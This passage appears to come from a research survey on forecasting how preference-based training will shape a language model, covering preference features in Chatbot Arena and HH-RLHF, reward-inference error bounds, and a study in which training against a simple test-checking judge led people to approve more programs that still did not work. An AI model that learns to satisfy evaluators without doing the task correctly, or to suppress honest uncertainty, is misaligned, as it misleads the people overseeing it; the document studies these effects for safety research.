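Some of the fitted weights show preferences that could be harmful to train on. In Chatbot Arena votes, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and many of the refused requests were harmful. In the HH-RLHF dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered it by 14 points. Movva and colleagues point out that a model could learn from this to avoid expressing any uncertainty, and an earlier study had found that training on HH-RLHF increases overconfidence. A forecast needs this kind of match, but here the result was known before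 the prediction was made.

In a third collection, responses fared 34 points worse when they mentioned environmental sustainability. Three-quarters of the people who made those choices placed themselves in the political centre or on the left, so hostility to the subject is unlikely to be the reason. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to penalise any mention of it, even in answers where it matters.

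Movva and colleagues also acted on one of the warnings by reversing up to 1,000 Arena choices in which people had favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal, then retraining a reward model. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9 to 46.2 per cent, where guessing would give 25, and its other scores did not clearly change. This shows that the feature influenced the reward model. They did not train a chatbot with it, so the effect on behaviour remains a prediction.

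Other work has extended feature discovery. In *Dataset Featurization*, Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues (2025) report that automatically discovered features predict preferences as well as expert-written ones. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) gives each readable feature its own weight inside the reward model, and *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* looks inside an existing reward model for the features that most affect its score. Looking inside the reward model suits forecasting because the agent will be trained to maximise that model's score.

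In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) found a trade-off between how readable features are and how well they predict the choices of three AI judges. One method produced 18 features with reliable descriptions and scored 0.61 to 0.66 at predicting the choices. Methods that learned their features from the choices themselves scored 0.81 to 0.84, but at most six of those features had reliable descriptions.

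The same work gives a reason to base forecasts on people's judgements rather than an AI judge's. On questions about academic life and the law, GPT-5.1 and Reddit users preferred the same answer only about 30 per cent of the time. GPT-5.1 tended to favour longer, more formal academic advice and more cautious legal advice. Weights fitted to its choices would often mispredict the direction in which training on the users' votes would change an agent.

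### When the model of the judge is slightly wrong

A forecast also depends on the rule that turns a person's values into choices, and every such rule is approximate. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how much a small error in that rule can distort the inferred reward. They studied demonstrations rather than pairwise choices, but the difficulty is similar.

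They first prove that, when actions can vary continuously, for any set of demonstrations there is a possible human who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose true reward is very far from the one the researcher infers. The proof constructs this person by changing the probabilities of only the actions that appear in the data, and such a targeted difference is unlikely to arise by chance.

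Their second result rules out such people by an assumption about how behaviour responds to reward. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate has made someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla popular again. Under the exact version of this assumption,

average squared error in the reward weights ≤ (2/c) × average error in the human model,

where c measures how sharply the probability of the observed behaviour falls off as the weights move away from their best values. The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. If c is 1 and the model's error is 0.02, the squared error in the weights averages at most 0.04, so a typical error is no more than about 0.2. Halving the model's error to 0.01 lowers that limit to about 0.14.

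The assumption must hold for real people as well as for the model, and Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which it fails. In their experiments, though, small errors in the human model did not lead to large errors in the reward, with either simulated biases or demonstrations from real people.

In simulations, *Human irrationality* (2021) found that using the wrong model of a person distorted the inferred reward much more than the person's own biases did. For example, someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a bigger one further away. Under a model in which they considered both, the two rewards will appear to be worth about the same. The choice between partial return and regret in the delivery game is also a choice between models of a person.

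Even accurate weights do not guarantee an accurate forecast. Hong and colleagues bound the error in the weights but not the loss from acting on them, because in some environments a small disagreement about reward leads to a large difference in behaviour. In the grasping example, the real grasp and the false one differ by half a point without the white lines. If the true penalty were 0.25 per second and a researcher estimated it at 0.05, the forecast would still favour the false grasp, but by only a tenth of a point. A small mistaken weight on contact would then be enough to reverse the forecast.

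### How far the procedure has got

Nobody appears to have completed all five steps on one task. The programming experiment by Wen and colleagues comes closest. In a pilot study, they watched people check programs and found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests. They used this to build a model of the judge that approves any program that passes the two simplest tests in the full set. The correlation between the model's verdicts and people's was 0.59, nearly as high as between one person's verdicts and another's (0.63) and higher than between people's verdicts and actual correctness (0.49).

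They then trained a language model to satisfy this simple judge, which matched people almost as well as they matched each other. The training led real people to approve more of the model's programs, but it did not make the programs more likely to work.

The study lacks two parts of the procedure. The researchers built the judge by hand instead of fitting its weights to people's choices, and they had no program-writing model trained on real human verdicts for comparison. They used the simple judge because no large enough collection of such verdicts existed. Their question-answering models learned from reward models fitted to real judgements, but nobody had written down readable criteria for those judgements and predicted the result from them.

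Question answering would therefore be a good place to try the whole procedure. Researchers could identify the features in existing judgements, fit their weights and publish the kinds of wrong answer they expect people to approve. They could then train one model on the fitted function and another on the full reward model, ask new evaluators to judge both, and count how many of the predicted errors appeared. A fair test would also compare the predictions with a simple guess, such as that the trained model will just write longer answers.
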